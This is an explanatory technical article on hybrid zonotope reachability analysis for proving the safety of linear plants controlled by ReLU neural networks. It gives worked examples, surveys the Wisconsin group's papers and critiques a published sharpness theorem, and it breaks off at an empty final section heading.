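# Hybrid zonotope reachability analysis for neural-network feedback control systems

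## What problem does the method solve, and what is a hybrid zonotope?

Hybrid zonotope reachability analysis is a technique for proving that a machine controlled by a neural network cannot get from its allowed starting states into an unsafe one. It computes how the whole set of states evolves over time. Simulation cannot prove safety, because each run follows a single trajectory and there are usually infinitely many allowed starting states. Yuhao Zhang, Xiangru Xu and Hang Zhang, of the Department of Mechanical Engineering at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, have developed the technique since 2022. A hybrid zonotope is a format for describing sets, including sets with dents or several separate parts.

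### The system and its reachable sets

The physical system that needs control, called the plant, moves in discrete time steps:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here x(t) is the state (a list of n numbers such as positions and speeds), u(t) is the control input, and A and B are fixed matrices. A neural network π computes the input from the state, u(t) = π(x(t)), so the closed-loop system is x(t+1) = A x(t) + B π(x(t)). Zhang and Xu (2022) call this a neural feedback system in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*.

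Each layer of the feedforward network multiplies the previous layer's output by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector. Every layer except the last then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each entry. Since ReLU is linear on either side of zero, the network is piecewise linear. The state space divides into regions with flat boundaries, and the network is given by one linear formula (plus a constant) in each. The number of regions makes the problem difficult, because each unstable neuron, meaning one whose input can be negative or positive over the set being analyzed, can double the number of cases.

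The forward reachable set R_t is the set of all states the system can be in after t steps from a given initial set. The backward reachable set contains every state from which the system enters a given target set after t steps. If the target is the unsafe region, the backward set contains exactly the starting states to avoid. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, argue that backward analysis can find violations more efficiently when unsafe states are rare or hard to reach from many initial states.

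Exact reachable sets can take a lot of computation, so many methods compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true reachable set and possibly more. If the over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe region, the true set doesn't either, so the system is safe. If it does overlap, the check is inconclusive, because the overlap may lie entirely outside the true set. With an exact set, the system is safe if and only if there is no overlap.

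A system with one state and one neuron is enough to show how a surplus arises:

x(t+1) = x(t) − ReLU(x(t)), with x(0) in [−1, 2]

A non-negative state goes to zero and a negative state stays where it is, so the true set after one step is [−1, 0]. Bounding the two terms separately puts x in [−1, 2] and −ReLU(x) in [−2, 0]. Adding every member of one interval to every member of the other (the Minkowski sum) gives [−3, 2]. The value −3 comes from pairing x = −1 with a ReLU output of 2, which the neuron produces only at x = 2. If the unsafe region is x ≥ 1, the exact set proves safety, but the sum overlaps the region and raises a false alarm. Applying the same procedure to [−3, 2] widens the bound to [−5, 2], while the true set is still [−1, 0].

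A tight description of the network's outputs is therefore not enough when the network is in a feedback loop. Here [−2, 0] is the exact range of the second term, but the result is still poor because the sum does not preserve which output belongs to which state. A description of the pairs (x, u) keeps that information. For a ReLU network, those pairs form a non-convex set, which ordinary convex formats cannot represent exactly.

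### From zonotope to hybrid zonotope

A zonotope is the image of a cube under a linear map and a shift:

Z = { c + Gξ : every entry of ξ lies in [−1, 1] }

The vector c is the centre, the entries of ξ are the factors, and the columns of G are the generators. In the plane, the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) with centre zero give a square, and adding a third generator (1, 1) gives a hexagon. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so a triangle is not a zonotope.

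Constrained zonotopes remove that limit by adding linear equations that the factors must satisfy:

Z = { c + Gξ : every entry of ξ lies in [−1, 1], Aξ = b }

(This A is a matrix of constraint coefficients, unrelated to the plant's A.) Adding a third factor with a zero generator and requiring ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ = −1 cuts the square down to a triangle. Since ξ₃ can be anything from −1 to 1, the equation amounts to ξ₁ + ξ₂ ≤ 0, which leaves the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With enough factors and equations, a constrained zonotope can describe any bounded convex polytope, but it cannot describe a nonconvex set.

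The hybrid zonotope adds factors that can take only the values −1 and 1:

Z = { c + Gᶜξᶜ + Gᵇξᵇ : entries of ξᶜ in [−1, 1], entries of ξᵇ in {−1, 1}, Aᶜξᶜ + Aᵇξᵇ = b }

The superscripts c and b mark the continuous and binary factors. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (Glunt, Robbins and colleagues, 2025) describes the complexity of a hybrid zonotope by its numbers of continuous factors, binary factors and equality constraints. A hybrid zonotope with no binary factors is a constrained zonotope, and if it also has no equality constraints, it is a zonotope.

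Fixing the values of all the binary factors leaves a constrained zonotope with centre c + Gᵇξᵇ and constraints Aᶜξᶜ = b − Aᵇξᵇ. With n binary factors, the set has up to 2ⁿ of these convex pieces, which all share the generator matrix Gᶜ and the constraint matrix Aᶜ. On a line, for example, the formula ξᶜ + 3ξᵇ₁ + 9ξᵇ₂ gives four separate intervals of width 2, centred at −12, −6, 6 and 12. If the coefficients keep tripling up to ten binary factors, eleven generators describe 1,024 intervals.

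The number of distinct pieces can be smaller, because some choices of ξᵇ leave the constraints without a solution and because pieces can overlap. For example, the two pieces of ξᶜ + 0.5ξᵇ overlap to form the single interval [−1.5, 1.5], which can be described without a binary factor.

In those examples the binary factors only moved copies of one shape around. Through the constraints they can also change the shape. Take points (p, q) in the plane with four continuous factors, one binary factor and two constraints:

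p = ½ξ₁ − ½ξ₂ and q = 1 + ½ξ₁ + ½ξ₂

ξ₁ + ξ₃ − ξᵇ = −1 and ξ₂ + ξ₄ + ξᵇ = −1

The factors ξ₃ and ξ₄, which do not appear in p or q, are slack variables that turn the inequalities ξ₁ ≤ ξᵇ and ξ₂ ≤ −ξᵇ into equations. When ξᵇ = 1, ξ₂ must be −1 while ξ₁ stays free, and the points form the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). When ξᵇ = −1, ξ₁ must be −1 while ξ₂ stays free, and the points form the segment from (0, 0) to (−1, 1). Together the two segments form a V, the graph of q = |p|. This set is not convex, because it contains (−1, 1) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, 1).

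A hybrid zonotope can represent any finite union of bounded polytopes, but not a curved set such as a disc. According to Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023) in *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, this restriction to flat faces is why the exact methods work only for linear plants and ReLU networks; a general nonlinear plant bends flat faces, so only an over-approximation is available.

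### Operations and the emptiness test

Reachability analysis with this format consists of a few set operations, each of which takes hybrid zonotopes in and gives a hybrid zonotope back.

A linear map multiplies every point by a matrix R. It replaces c, Gᶜ and Gᵇ with Rc, RGᶜ and RGᵇ and leaves the constraints unchanged, so the complexity stays the same. When the points are pairs (x, u), the map (x, u) ↦ Ax + Bu produces the next states while keeping each input paired with its own state. In the one-neuron system, this gives [−1, 0] rather than [−3, 2].

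The Cartesian product of two sets contains every pair of a point from the first and a point from the second. To compute it for two hybrid zonotopes, one stacks their centres and places their matrices in diagonal blocks, so the complexity of the product is the sum of their complexities. Repeating this operation builds the set for a whole layer from a set that describes a single neuron.

The generalised intersection keeps those points x of a set X for which Rx lies in another set Y. The new set inherits the centre of X and the factors and constraints of both sets, plus one further block of equations that makes the two descriptions agree:

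R(c_X + G_X ξ_X) = c_Y + G_Y ξ_Y

Here G and ξ include both the continuous and the binary parts. The factors of Y now only restrict the point and no longer move it. The result has the combined complexity of the two sets, plus one equation for each dimension of Y. When R is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary intersection.

The union is more complicated. Trevor Bird and Neera Jain derived an identity for it, which Zhang and Xu write out for two constrained zonotopes. The identity adds a binary factor ξᵇ that selects one of the two sets. The combined set has the centre of the first set when ξᵇ = 1 and that of the second when ξᵇ = −1. Extra constraints hold every factor of the first set to |ξ| ≤ (1 + ξᵇ)/2 and every factor of the second to |ξ| ≤ (1 − ξᵇ)/2, so the factors of the unselected set are all zero. Zero factors would violate that set's equations Aξ = b unless b = 0, so the identity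 also uses ξᵇ to scale the right-hand side of each set's equations, to b when the set is selected and to zero when it is not.

Each bound on an absolute value is two inequalities, and each inequality needs a slack factor and an equation. Two line segments with one factor each therefore become a hybrid zonotope with six continuous factors, one binary factor and four constraints, the same count that Zhang and colleagues obtain for the two branches of a ReLU. This mechanical construction rarely gives the smallest description of a set. The V above, for example, needed only four continuous factors, one binary factor and two constraints.

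It remains to find out whether a set contains any point at all, since a proof of safety comes down to showing that the intersection of a reachable set with the unsafe region is empty. The centre and the generators play no part in this. A hybrid zonotope is non-empty exactly when some choice of factors meets the constraints, and Zhang and Xu state the test as a minimisation:

min { largest |ξᶜᵢ| : Aᶜξᶜ + Aᵇξᵇ = b, ξᵇ entries in {−1, 1} } ≤ 1

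The program lets the continuous factors leave the interval [−1, 1] and minimizes their largest absolute value. If the minimum is above 1, the set is empty. This is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) because some variables are binary and everything else is linear.

Whether the V contains the point (0, 1) can be tested by hand. Intersecting the V with that point forces ξ₁ = ξ₂ = 0, and the two constraints become ξ₃ = ξᵇ − 1 and ξ₄ = −ξᵇ − 1. With either value of ξᵇ, one of these factors equals −2, so the minimum is 2 and the intersection is empty, which is correct because (0, 1) is not in the V. If ξᵇ could take any value between −1 and 1, then ξᵇ = 0 would give ξ₃ = ξ₄ = −1 and a minimum of 1, and the test would wrongly include the point. Allowing these intermediate values is called the convex relaxation. It makes the problem much easier to solve, but it fills in the V to form a triangle.

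MILPs are NP-hard, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Zhang and Xu rely on commercial solvers such as Gurobi, which are often much faster than that because they can rule out many combinations of binary values at once. The number of pieces is still exponential, but the binary factors encode them implicitly, so a solver may never have to list them all.

### Where the method came from

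*Hybrid zonotopes* (Bird, Pangborn, Jain and Koeln, 2021) introduced the hybrid zonotope for mixed logical dynamical systems, which combine continuous quantities with on/off logic, rather than for neural networks. In these systems, as in ReLU networks, each switch can split the reachable set, and the number of convex pieces can grow exponentially. The article, published in *Automatica* in August 2023, also uses binary trees to record which combinations of binary factors give non-empty pieces, so that redundant ones can be removed.

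The Wisconsin group adopted the format after its own earlier method ran into this growth. In April 2022, Zhang and Xu's *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* computed exact reachable sets for linear plants as explicit lists of constrained zonotopes. Whenever a piece crosses a neuron's zero line, the algorithm splits it in two, sets the neuron's output to zero on the negative part and carries both parts forward. In the worst case, the list grows exponentially with the number of layers and neurons, and it keeps growing with each time step. A safety proof needs one linear program for every combination of piece, time step and unsafe set. If every piece splits once per step, five steps and one unsafe set require 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 programs.

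The same paper has a cheaper variant that covers the two branches of each unstable ReLU with a triangle. This keeps a single convex set per time step and brings the count down to five, but the result is an over-approximation. The hybrid zonotope offered a way to keep one set per step without giving up exactness, and most of the group's later papers on reachable sets build on it. In order of date, going by the preprints and by the lists that ARC Lab (Xu's laboratory) and Zhang maintain, they are:

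- April 2022: *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* computes exact forward sets as lists of convex pieces.
- October 2022: *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* puts each forward set into one hybrid zonotope.
- March 2023: *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* adds exact backward sets and cuts the growth in complexity per neuron from exponential to linear.
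- October 2023: *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems With Nonlinear Plant Models* over-approximates backward sets for nonlinear plants and other activation functions.
- June 2024: *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems with Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency* lets the user trade accuracy for speed in both directions.
- March 2025: *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* takes the approach to convolutional networks, the type common in image processing.
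- 2025: *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability* goes back to unions of constrained zonotopes, this time to compute control sequences that reach a goal.
- 2025: *Safe Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Constrained Zonotopes* computes control sequences that stay safe under bounded disturbances.
- January 2026: *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* applies hybrid zonotopes to networks that carry a hidden state from one step to the next.

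## How are exact reachable sets computed and used to prove safety?

Linear maps propagate a hybrid zonotope exactly through the plant and each layer's weights and biases, so the ReLU function is the only obstacle to an exact reachable set. The Wisconsin group's 2022 method splits the set of states in two at each unstable neuron. The group's 2023 method builds a set for the network itself and then combines it with the set of states, which uses far fewer factors than the earlier one.

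### Splitting the set at each neuron

In the October 2022 paper, Zhang and Xu pass the set of states through the network one neuron at a time. After applying a layer's weights and bias, their algorithm solves MILPs to find the smallest and largest input of each neuron over the current set. If the input is never negative, the set stays unchanged. If it is never positive, the algorithm sets that neuron's coordinate to zero. If it can be either, the neuron is unstable, and the algorithm splits the set and zeroes that coordinate in the negative part. The group's earlier constrained-zonotope method did the same, but the new algorithm then rejoins the two parts with the union operation.

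This gives the exact set of control inputs u, but computing the next states requires the pairs (x, u). The factors of the original state set remain in every part, so Zhang and Xu repeat the state's generators and pad them with zero columns to match the factors of the output set. State and input then depend on the same factors, so adding Ax to Bu combines each state with its own input. The proof of exactness shows that the true set and the computed set contain each other.

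However, both parts inherit every factor of the set before the split, and the union adds one more binary factor, so n binary factors become 2n + 1. If the initial set is convex, the count is 1, 3 and 7 after the first three unstable neurons, and 2ᴺ − 1 after N. Ten unstable neurons can thus lead to 1,023 binary factors, although ten would be enough to label their 1,024 on/off patterns. Zhang and Xu put the worst-case growth in continuous factors on the order of 4ᴺ. It may be faster, because the union identity turns each continuous factor into at least six (two copies, each with two slack factors) unless something removes the redundant ones.

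### A set for the network itself

In their March 2023 paper on backward reachability, Zhang and colleagues avoid the copying by describing the ReLU function before any set of states comes in. Over an input interval [−a, b], the graph of ReLU consists of two line segments, one from (−a, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (b, b). A single binary factor selects between them. With z for the neuron's input and y for its output, the published version of the paper has:

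z = b/2 − (a/2)ξ₁ − (b/2)ξ₂ − (a/2)ξᵇ and y = b/2 − (b/2)ξ₂

ξ₁ + ξ₃ + ξᵇ = 1 and ξ₂ + ξ₄ − ξᵇ = 1

For a = 1 and b = 2, the first line becomes z = 1 − ½ξ₁ − ξ₂ − ½ξᵇ and y = 1 − ξ₂. If ξᵇ = 1, the second constraint becomes ξ₂ + ξ₄ = 2, which forces ξ₂ = 1, while ξ₁ stays free. Then y = 0 and z = −½ − ½ξ₁, which covers [−1, 0], so the neuron is off. If ξᵇ = −1, the first constraint forces ξ₁ = 1, while ξ₂ stays free. Then z and y both equal 1 − ξ₂, which covers [0, 2], so the neuron is on.

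This description needs four continuous factors, one binary factor and two constraints. The preprint used the unsimplified union, which has six continuous factors, one binary factor and four constraints. Zhang and colleagues removed two redundant continuous factors and two constraints for the version in *IEEE Control Systems Letters*.

Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas independently arrived at the same smaller count in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023). They start from a parallelogram with corners (−a, 0), (0, 0), (a, a) and (0, a). Its bottom edge is the "off" segment of ReLU, and its right-hand edge is the "on" segment. A binary factor shifts a copy of the parallelogram between two positions, and in each position the copy touches the original along exactly one of these edges. Together, the two intersections form the graph of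 ReLU.

Both groups build the set for a layer by taking the Cartesian product of the single-neuron sets and reordering the coordinates so that all inputs come before all outputs. A generalised intersection then restricts the inputs to values that the previous layer can produce. This adds one equation per neuron, bringing the total for each hidden neuron to four continuous factors, one binary factor and three constraints (six, one and five in the preprint). Projecting onto the outputs gives the input set of the next layer, and the last layer applies only a linear map.

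No step discards the factors of the state domain X, the set of states under consideration. Stacking the generators of X on top of those of the final output therefore gives the set of all pairs

H = { (x, u) : x in X, u = π(x) }

This is the graph set of the network. Building it takes only matrix operations, with no optimisation, provided a and b are large enough.

The safety proof relies on [−a, b] containing every input the neurons can receive. If the interval is too narrow, the intersection deletes every state that would push a neuron's input outside it, and a proof based on the remaining states could miss a collision. An interval wider than necessary still gives an exact set, because the intersection removes the excess.

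Using a single wide interval for all neurons treats every neuron as unstable, which can add unnecessary binary factors. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems With Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2024) computes separate bounds for each neuron by solving MILPs. If the bounds show that a neuron is always on or always off, its graph is a single segment and needs no binary factor.

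### Forward and backward steps

The forward step keeps those pairs in H whose state lies in the current reachable set R_t, and then applies the plant equation to them:

R_{t+1} = [A B] (H ∩ R_t)

Here the intersection applies to the x part of each pair. Ortiz and colleagues state the step in this form.

For a backward step, one keeps the pairs whose next state lies in the target set T and reads off their x part:

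P(T) = { x : (x, u) in H and Ax + Bu in T }

The formula combines the factors of H and T and adds n equations requiring Ax + Bu to equal a point of T. Zhang and colleagues prove both inclusions. For any state that leads into T, there are factor values that satisfy all the equations. Conversely, any factor values that satisfy them describe a state x, the network's actual output for x, and a next state inside T. The formula doesn't require inverting A or the network, which is useful because many states can lead to the same next state.

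The one-neuron system x(t+1) = x(t) − ReLU(x(t)) on [−1, 2] shows how this works. Its graph set is the neuron description above with a = 1 and b = 2, where z is now the state x and y is the output u. Subtracting gives the next state:

x − u = −½ξ₁ − ½ξᵇ

Let the target be [−1, −0.5], written as −0.75 + 0.25ξ₅. The backward step adds the equation −½ξ₁ − ½ξᵇ = −0.75 + 0.25ξ₅.

- With the neuron off (ξᵇ = 1), the equation becomes ξ₁ = ½ − ½ξ₅, so ξ₁ ranges over [0, 1]. The state x = −½ − ½ξ₁ then ranges over [−1, −0.5].
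- With the neuron on (ξᵇ = −1), ξ₁ must be 1 and the next state is 0. The equation would require ξ₅ = 3, which is outside [−1, 1], so this branch contributes nothing.

The exact backward set is therefore [−1, −0.5]. Ignoring the pairing and adding the target to the full output range [0, 2] would give [−1, 1.5], which wrongly includes states that go to zero.

Repeating either step gives the sets for longer horizons. The complexity grows linearly with the number of steps, because each step brings in one more copy of the network's graph set. Suppose X has g continuous factors, b binary factors and c constraints, and the initial or target set has g₀, b₀ and c₀. For N hidden neurons and n state variables, the counts are:

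| Set | Continuous factors | Binary factors | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph set H | g + 4N | b + N | c + 3N |
| Reachable set after T steps, forward or backward | T(g + 4N) + g₀ | T(b + N) + b₀ | T(c + 3N + n) + c₀ |
| Double integrator, T = 5 | 352 | 85 | 265 |

The last row comes from an example by Zhang and colleagues that uses a double integrator, a simple model of an object with a position and a velocity whose control input is its acceleration. The controller has hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, but the counts in the table use N = 17 rather than 15 because the actuator has limits.

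Real actuators cannot deliver arbitrarily large inputs, so the plant receives the network's output clipped to a range [u_min, u_max]. ReLU functions can do the clipping exactly:

sat(u) = ReLU(−ReLU(u_max − u) + u_max − u_min) + u_min

The inner ReLU caps u at u_max, and the outer one keeps it from falling below u_min. With limits −1 and 1, an output of 3 becomes ReLU(0 + 2) − 1 = 1, and an output of −4 becomes ReLU(−5 + 2) − 1 = −1. The clipped controller is another ReLU network with two more layers, each with one neuron per control input, so the same formulas apply. For the double integrator, clipping raises the number of neurons from 15 to 17. If all 17 are unstable, the 2022 construction could require 131,071 binary factors for a single step.

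Even 85 binary factors allow about 4 × 10²⁵ combinations, but usually very few satisfy the constraints. In one example from the March 2023 preprint, a five-step backward set with 60 binary factors consists of 31 polytopes. In a 40-neuron network that Ortiz and colleagues trained to approximate cos(x₁) + sin(x₂), 829 of the 2⁴⁰ combinations are feasible. These are small networks with two inputs, so the counts are weak evidence of how many pieces a large network would produce.

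### The safety condition

A trajectory starts in the initial set X₀ and is in the unsafe region O at step t exactly when R_t and O have a point in common. Looking backward, this happens exactly when X₀ and P_t(O) have a point in common. Since the sets are exact, the system is safe for T steps if and only if all T of these intersections are empty. (The overlap of X₀ with O itself, at step zero, needs a separate check.)

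Each intersection is a hybrid zonotope, so the emptiness test applies to it. For the backward version the condition is that, for every t from 1 to T,

min { largest |ξᶜᵢ| : constraints of P_t(O), constraints of X₀, both sets give the same point } > 1

where the binary factors must be −1 or 1. If the equations have no solution at all, the minimum counts as infinite. Because the sets are exact, a minimum of 1 or less proves that the system is unsafe, and the factor values that the solver finds give an initial state from which the trajectory enters O.

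In the one-neuron system, let the unsafe region be [−1, −0.5] and the initial set [0, 2], written as 1 + ξ₆. Requiring the two descriptions of x to agree adds the equation 1 − ½ξ₁ − ξ₂ − ½ξᵇ = 1 + ξ₆. The smallest possible value of the largest factor is 11/9 with the neuron off and 5/3 with it on. The overall minimum, 11/9, exceeds the factor limit of 1, so no state in [0, 2] enters the unsafe region in one step. This minimum measures how far the factors would have to leave their allowed range, which depends on how the sets are written, so it is not a distance.

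For the double integrator, Zhang and colleagues defined the unsafe region as positions between 4.5 and 5 with velocities between −0.25 and 0.25. The condition held for all five steps. The largest of the five programs has 354 continuous variables, 85 binary variables and 267 constraints.

The proof is about the model, so it is not guaranteed to hold for the real machine if A and B are wrong or if there is wind or sensor noise. Zhang and colleagues say that the method still applies if hybrid zonotopes bound the modelling error and the noise, but the example has neither. The backward recursion also assumes that the state never leaves X, because the computed sets would miss a trajectory that left X and came back. For the double integrator, inputs between −1 and 1 keep the position between −11.75 and 15.75 over five steps, well inside the chosen domain of [−40, 40].

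The proof also covers only the sampled moments. Suppose the double integrator is at position 4.4 with velocity 0.5 and the input is −1 for one time step. At the next sample it is back at position 4.4, with velocity −0.5, and both samples are outside the unsafe region. Halfway between them, it is at position 4.525 with velocity zero, which is inside the unsafe region. A proof for five steps also does not cover the sixth. Proving safety for all time would need a further argument, such as a set of safe states that the system can never leave.

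### What "exact" means on a computer

The theorems assume real-number arithmetic, but Zhang and colleagues run their checks in MATLAB with Gurobi, which uses floating-point numbers and accepts small constraint violations. In the double-integrator example, a and b are both 400. If a solver accepted ξᵇ = 0.99999 in place of 1, a neuron that should be off could output up to 0.002 instead of zero.

An error of this kind enlarges the set, so it tends to cause false alarms rather than false proofs. Rounding elsewhere, such as in the matrices or in the bounds the solver uses to rule out combinations, can cause either. A reported violation is easy to check by simulating the system from the initial state that the solver returns. A reported proof has no comparably easy check, and the 2023 letter does not bound the numerical error. A minimum well above 1 is more reassuring than one just above it, but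 a fully rigorous proof would need exact arithmetic or a certificate that a separate program can verify. The network on the machine also rounds its calculations, and the theorems do not account for that rounding either.

### Why not write one large MILP?

An engineer could also encode the whole problem directly as one MILP, without computing sets. It would have variables for the state and the neurons at each of the T steps, constraints for the plant and the ReLU functions, and the requirement that the trajectory start in X₀ and end in O. This unrolled program is also exact, and if it treats every neuron as unstable, it has the same TN binary variables as the set-based method, or 85 for the double integrator. The set-based method is therefore still exponential in the worst case. A hybrid zonotope is essentially the feasible set of a MILP together with a linear map that turns its solutions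 into points.

The advantage is that the result is a set, which can be used in further operations. Once the backward set of an unsafe region is built, it can be checked against any initial set inside X with only new emptiness tests. Ortiz and colleagues make the same point about the network's graph set, which stays the same when the input set changes. A direct encoding could also keep its network constraints and replace the others, so the advantage is more convenience than computing power.

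Ortiz and colleagues stack the states of a double integrator at steps 0 to 5 into one hybrid zonotope. Only 8 combinations of values for its 60 binary factors are feasible, and each corresponds to a different sequence of linear control laws. The stacked set shows which part of the initial square follows which sequence. Reachable sets can also be used to prove that the system reaches a goal, by testing whether the final set lies entirely inside the goal region. This test is again a mixed-integer problem.

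In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) use a set of pairs (x₁, x_t) that links each starting state to the state at step t. Restricting x₁ to an initial set leaves the values of x_t that form the forward reachable set, and restricting x_t to a target set leaves the values of x₁ that form the backward one. The same set of pairs can be reused for any initial set or target within the domain.

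## What is lost when the sets are simplified, and how far does the method extend?

Each binary factor can double the number of cases in the final MILP, so most attempts to reduce computation aim to remove binary factors. Convex relaxation makes them continuous. Relaxing k factors of a set with n_g continuous and n_b binary factors leaves n_g + k continuous and n_b − k binary factors. The relaxed set still contains every point of the original, since the relaxed factors can still equal −1 or 1, so an empty intersection with the unsafe region still proves safety. If all binary factors are relaxed, the emptiness test is a linear program.

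Relaxation adds points that are not in the original set. A full relaxation is convex, so at best it equals the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the original. A hybrid zonotope is called sharp if its full relaxation equals the convex hull. The V in the first section is sharp because its relaxation is exactly the triangle between its arms. Glunt and colleagues point out that sharpness is a property of the description, not the set, so two descriptions of the same set can relax to different sets. Sharpness also helps with exact calculations, because MILP solvers use relaxations to rule out groups of cases, and tighter relaxations rule out more of them.

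### The convex-hull theorem

In their October 2022 paper, Zhang and Xu state a theorem that every forward reachable set from their neuron-splitting algorithm is sharp. If the theorem holds, relaxing all the binary factors would give the convex hull of the reachable set with very little computation.

The proof starts from a lemma about the union of two constrained zonotopes. Relaxing the binary factor that selects between them gives their convex hull, because the relaxed factor can mix the two sets in any proportion. The proof then applies the lemma to remove one binary factor at a time. The paper illustrates the theorem with a set that has only one binary factor, which the lemma already covers.

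The theorem fails with two neurons. (Neither the calculation here nor the backward one below comes from the papers.) Suppose a network feeds x in [−1, 1] to two identical ReLU neurons. Their outputs are always equal, so the true output set is the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which is convex and therefore its own convex hull.

The algorithm begins with the points (x, x) and splits them at the first neuron. This gives two segments, one from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and one from (0, −1) to (0, 0). Relaxing the factor that selects between them gives the triangle with corners (0, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which contains (0.5, 0), the midpoint of (0, −1) and (1, 1). The second neuron leaves that point unchanged because its second coordinate is already zero. The algorithm relaxes only at the end, but the final set still contains the constraints from the first split, so the result also includes (0.5, 0).

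This becomes a feedback system if the last layer subtracts one output from the other and the plant is x(t+1) = u(t). The next state is then always 0, but the relaxed reachable set includes 0.5. Trained networks are unlikely to contain identical neurons, but all neurons in a layer depend on the same inputs, so milder versions of this mismatch are probably common.

The proof fails at the second neuron because the algorithm cuts the set along that neuron's zero line before forming the second union, and by then the set already has a binary factor. Cutting the relaxation of the two exact segments produces the point (0.5, 0), which cutting the segments themselves does not. Robbins, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid System Planning using a Mixed-Integer ADMM Heuristic and Hybrid Zonotopes*, state the general rule that linear maps, Cartesian products and Minkowski sums preserve sharpness,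 but generalised intersections do not.

Glunt and colleagues also report a problem with the union step. They plot two sharp sets whose union, formed with the earlier identity, has a relaxation larger than its convex hull. The reason is not obvious from the algebra, because the identity scales each factor separately, which should give the hull of the two relaxations. The two-neuron example does not depend on the reason, since the cut alone is enough to make the theorem fail.

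The proposed replacement identity comes with a proof that it preserves sharpness, but the printed formula does not seem to do so in general. The formula limits only the sum of each set's factors. For example, the interval [−1, 1] can be written as ξ₁ − ξ₂, with both factors between 0 and 1. In the union of this interval with itself, when the two copies have equal weights, each can still have ξ₁ = 1 and ξ₂ = 0. The copies then add up to 2, and the relaxation is [−2, 2] instead of [−1, 1].

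The reformulation-linearization technique can make any hybrid zonotope sharp. It multiplies constraints by binary variables and replaces the products with new variables. Applying it to full depth gives the convex hull, but the description can grow exponentially.

The theorem covers only the 2022 splitting algorithm. The graph-set method that replaced it has the same weakness, as the one-neuron system x(t+1) = x(t) − ReLU(x(t)) shows. The exact backward set of the target [−1, −0.5] was [−1, −0.5]. If the binary factor is relaxed, the neuron's constraints become ξ₁ ≥ −ξᵇ and ξ₂ ≥ ξᵇ, and the target requires ξ₁ + ξᵇ to lie between 1 and 2. The state is

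x = 1 − ½(ξ₁ + ξᵇ) − ξ₂

Setting ξ₁ = 1, ξᵇ = 0 and ξ₂ = 0 satisfies these conditions and gives x = 0.5, the largest possible value. The smallest is still −1, so the relaxed backward set is [−1, 0.5], three times as long as the true one. It includes the state 0.5 because the relaxation allows the neuron to output 1 there, although its actual output is 0.5.

For the initial set [0, 2], the exact calculation proved safety, but the relaxed set overlaps the initial set on [0, 0.5] and raises a false alarm. In the forward calculation from the whole domain [−1, 2], the same relaxation gives the exact answer, [−1, 0]. The forward step only applies a linear map to the neuron's triangle, whereas the backward step intersects the triangle with the target set. Relaxed sets are always sound, but they are therefore not always the tightest convex sets available.

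### Removing continuous factors

Relaxation does not reduce the total number of factors. Zhang and Xu give two ways to remove continuous ones.

One simplification method leaves the set unchanged. It stacks each factor's generator on top of that factor's constraint coefficients to form a column, then looks for parallel columns. If one column is twice another, the two factors appear in every formula only as ξ₁ + 2ξ₂. This sum takes the same values as 3ξ, so a single factor can replace both.

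The other way removes a factor and a constraint together. It solves the constraint for the factor, substitutes the result everywhere and drops the requirement that the factor lie in [−1, 1]. Dropping that requirement can enlarge the set. In the first section, for example, the constraint ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ = −1 cut a square down to a triangle, and eliminating ξ₃ brings back the whole square. If the factor's limits are redundant, the set stays the same. The group used this step to remove redundant factors from its description of two-piece activation functions.

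### Choosing what to simplify

These reductions work on a finished set and do not use the structure of the network. The 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues simplifies individual neurons while it builds the graph set. The user sets two parameters, a tolerance δ for removing neurons and a threshold γ for relaxing them.

The method's MILP bounds on each neuron's input also give the range of its output. In each layer, a further MILP groups neurons whose output ranges fit into a common interval with a radius of at most δ. The groups are chosen to cover many neurons with few groups and small radii. The method then removes the grouped neurons and adds the interval of their possible contributions to the next layer's bias. For example, a neuron with outputs in [0.9, 1.1] and an outgoing weight of 2 is replaced by the interval [1.8, 2.2]. The interval contains every possible contribution, but the link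 between each state and its contribution is lost.

The remaining unstable neurons either keep their exact graph or get the triangle that encloses it. If a neuron's input range is [α, β], with α below zero and β above, the method uses the triangle when

|α|/β ≤ γ or β/|α| ≤ γ

It relaxes neurons whose range lies mostly on one side of zero. With γ = 0.2, it would relax a neuron with range [−1, 9] but not one with range [−5, 5]. At γ = 1, it relaxes every neuron, because one of the two ratios is always at most 1.

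The result is exact when both parameters are zero, because the method then removes only neurons with constant output and keeps the exact graph of every unstable neuron. Larger values reduce accuracy and are intended to save time, but they do not always make the calculation faster. In the paper's ground-robot example, removing more neurons slowed the forward calculation.

The ratio test also does not account for scale. It always relaxes [−10, 100] before [−0.01, 0.01], although the triangle for the first interval has an area of 500 and the triangle for the second has an area of 0.00005.

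### Nonlinear plants and other activation functions

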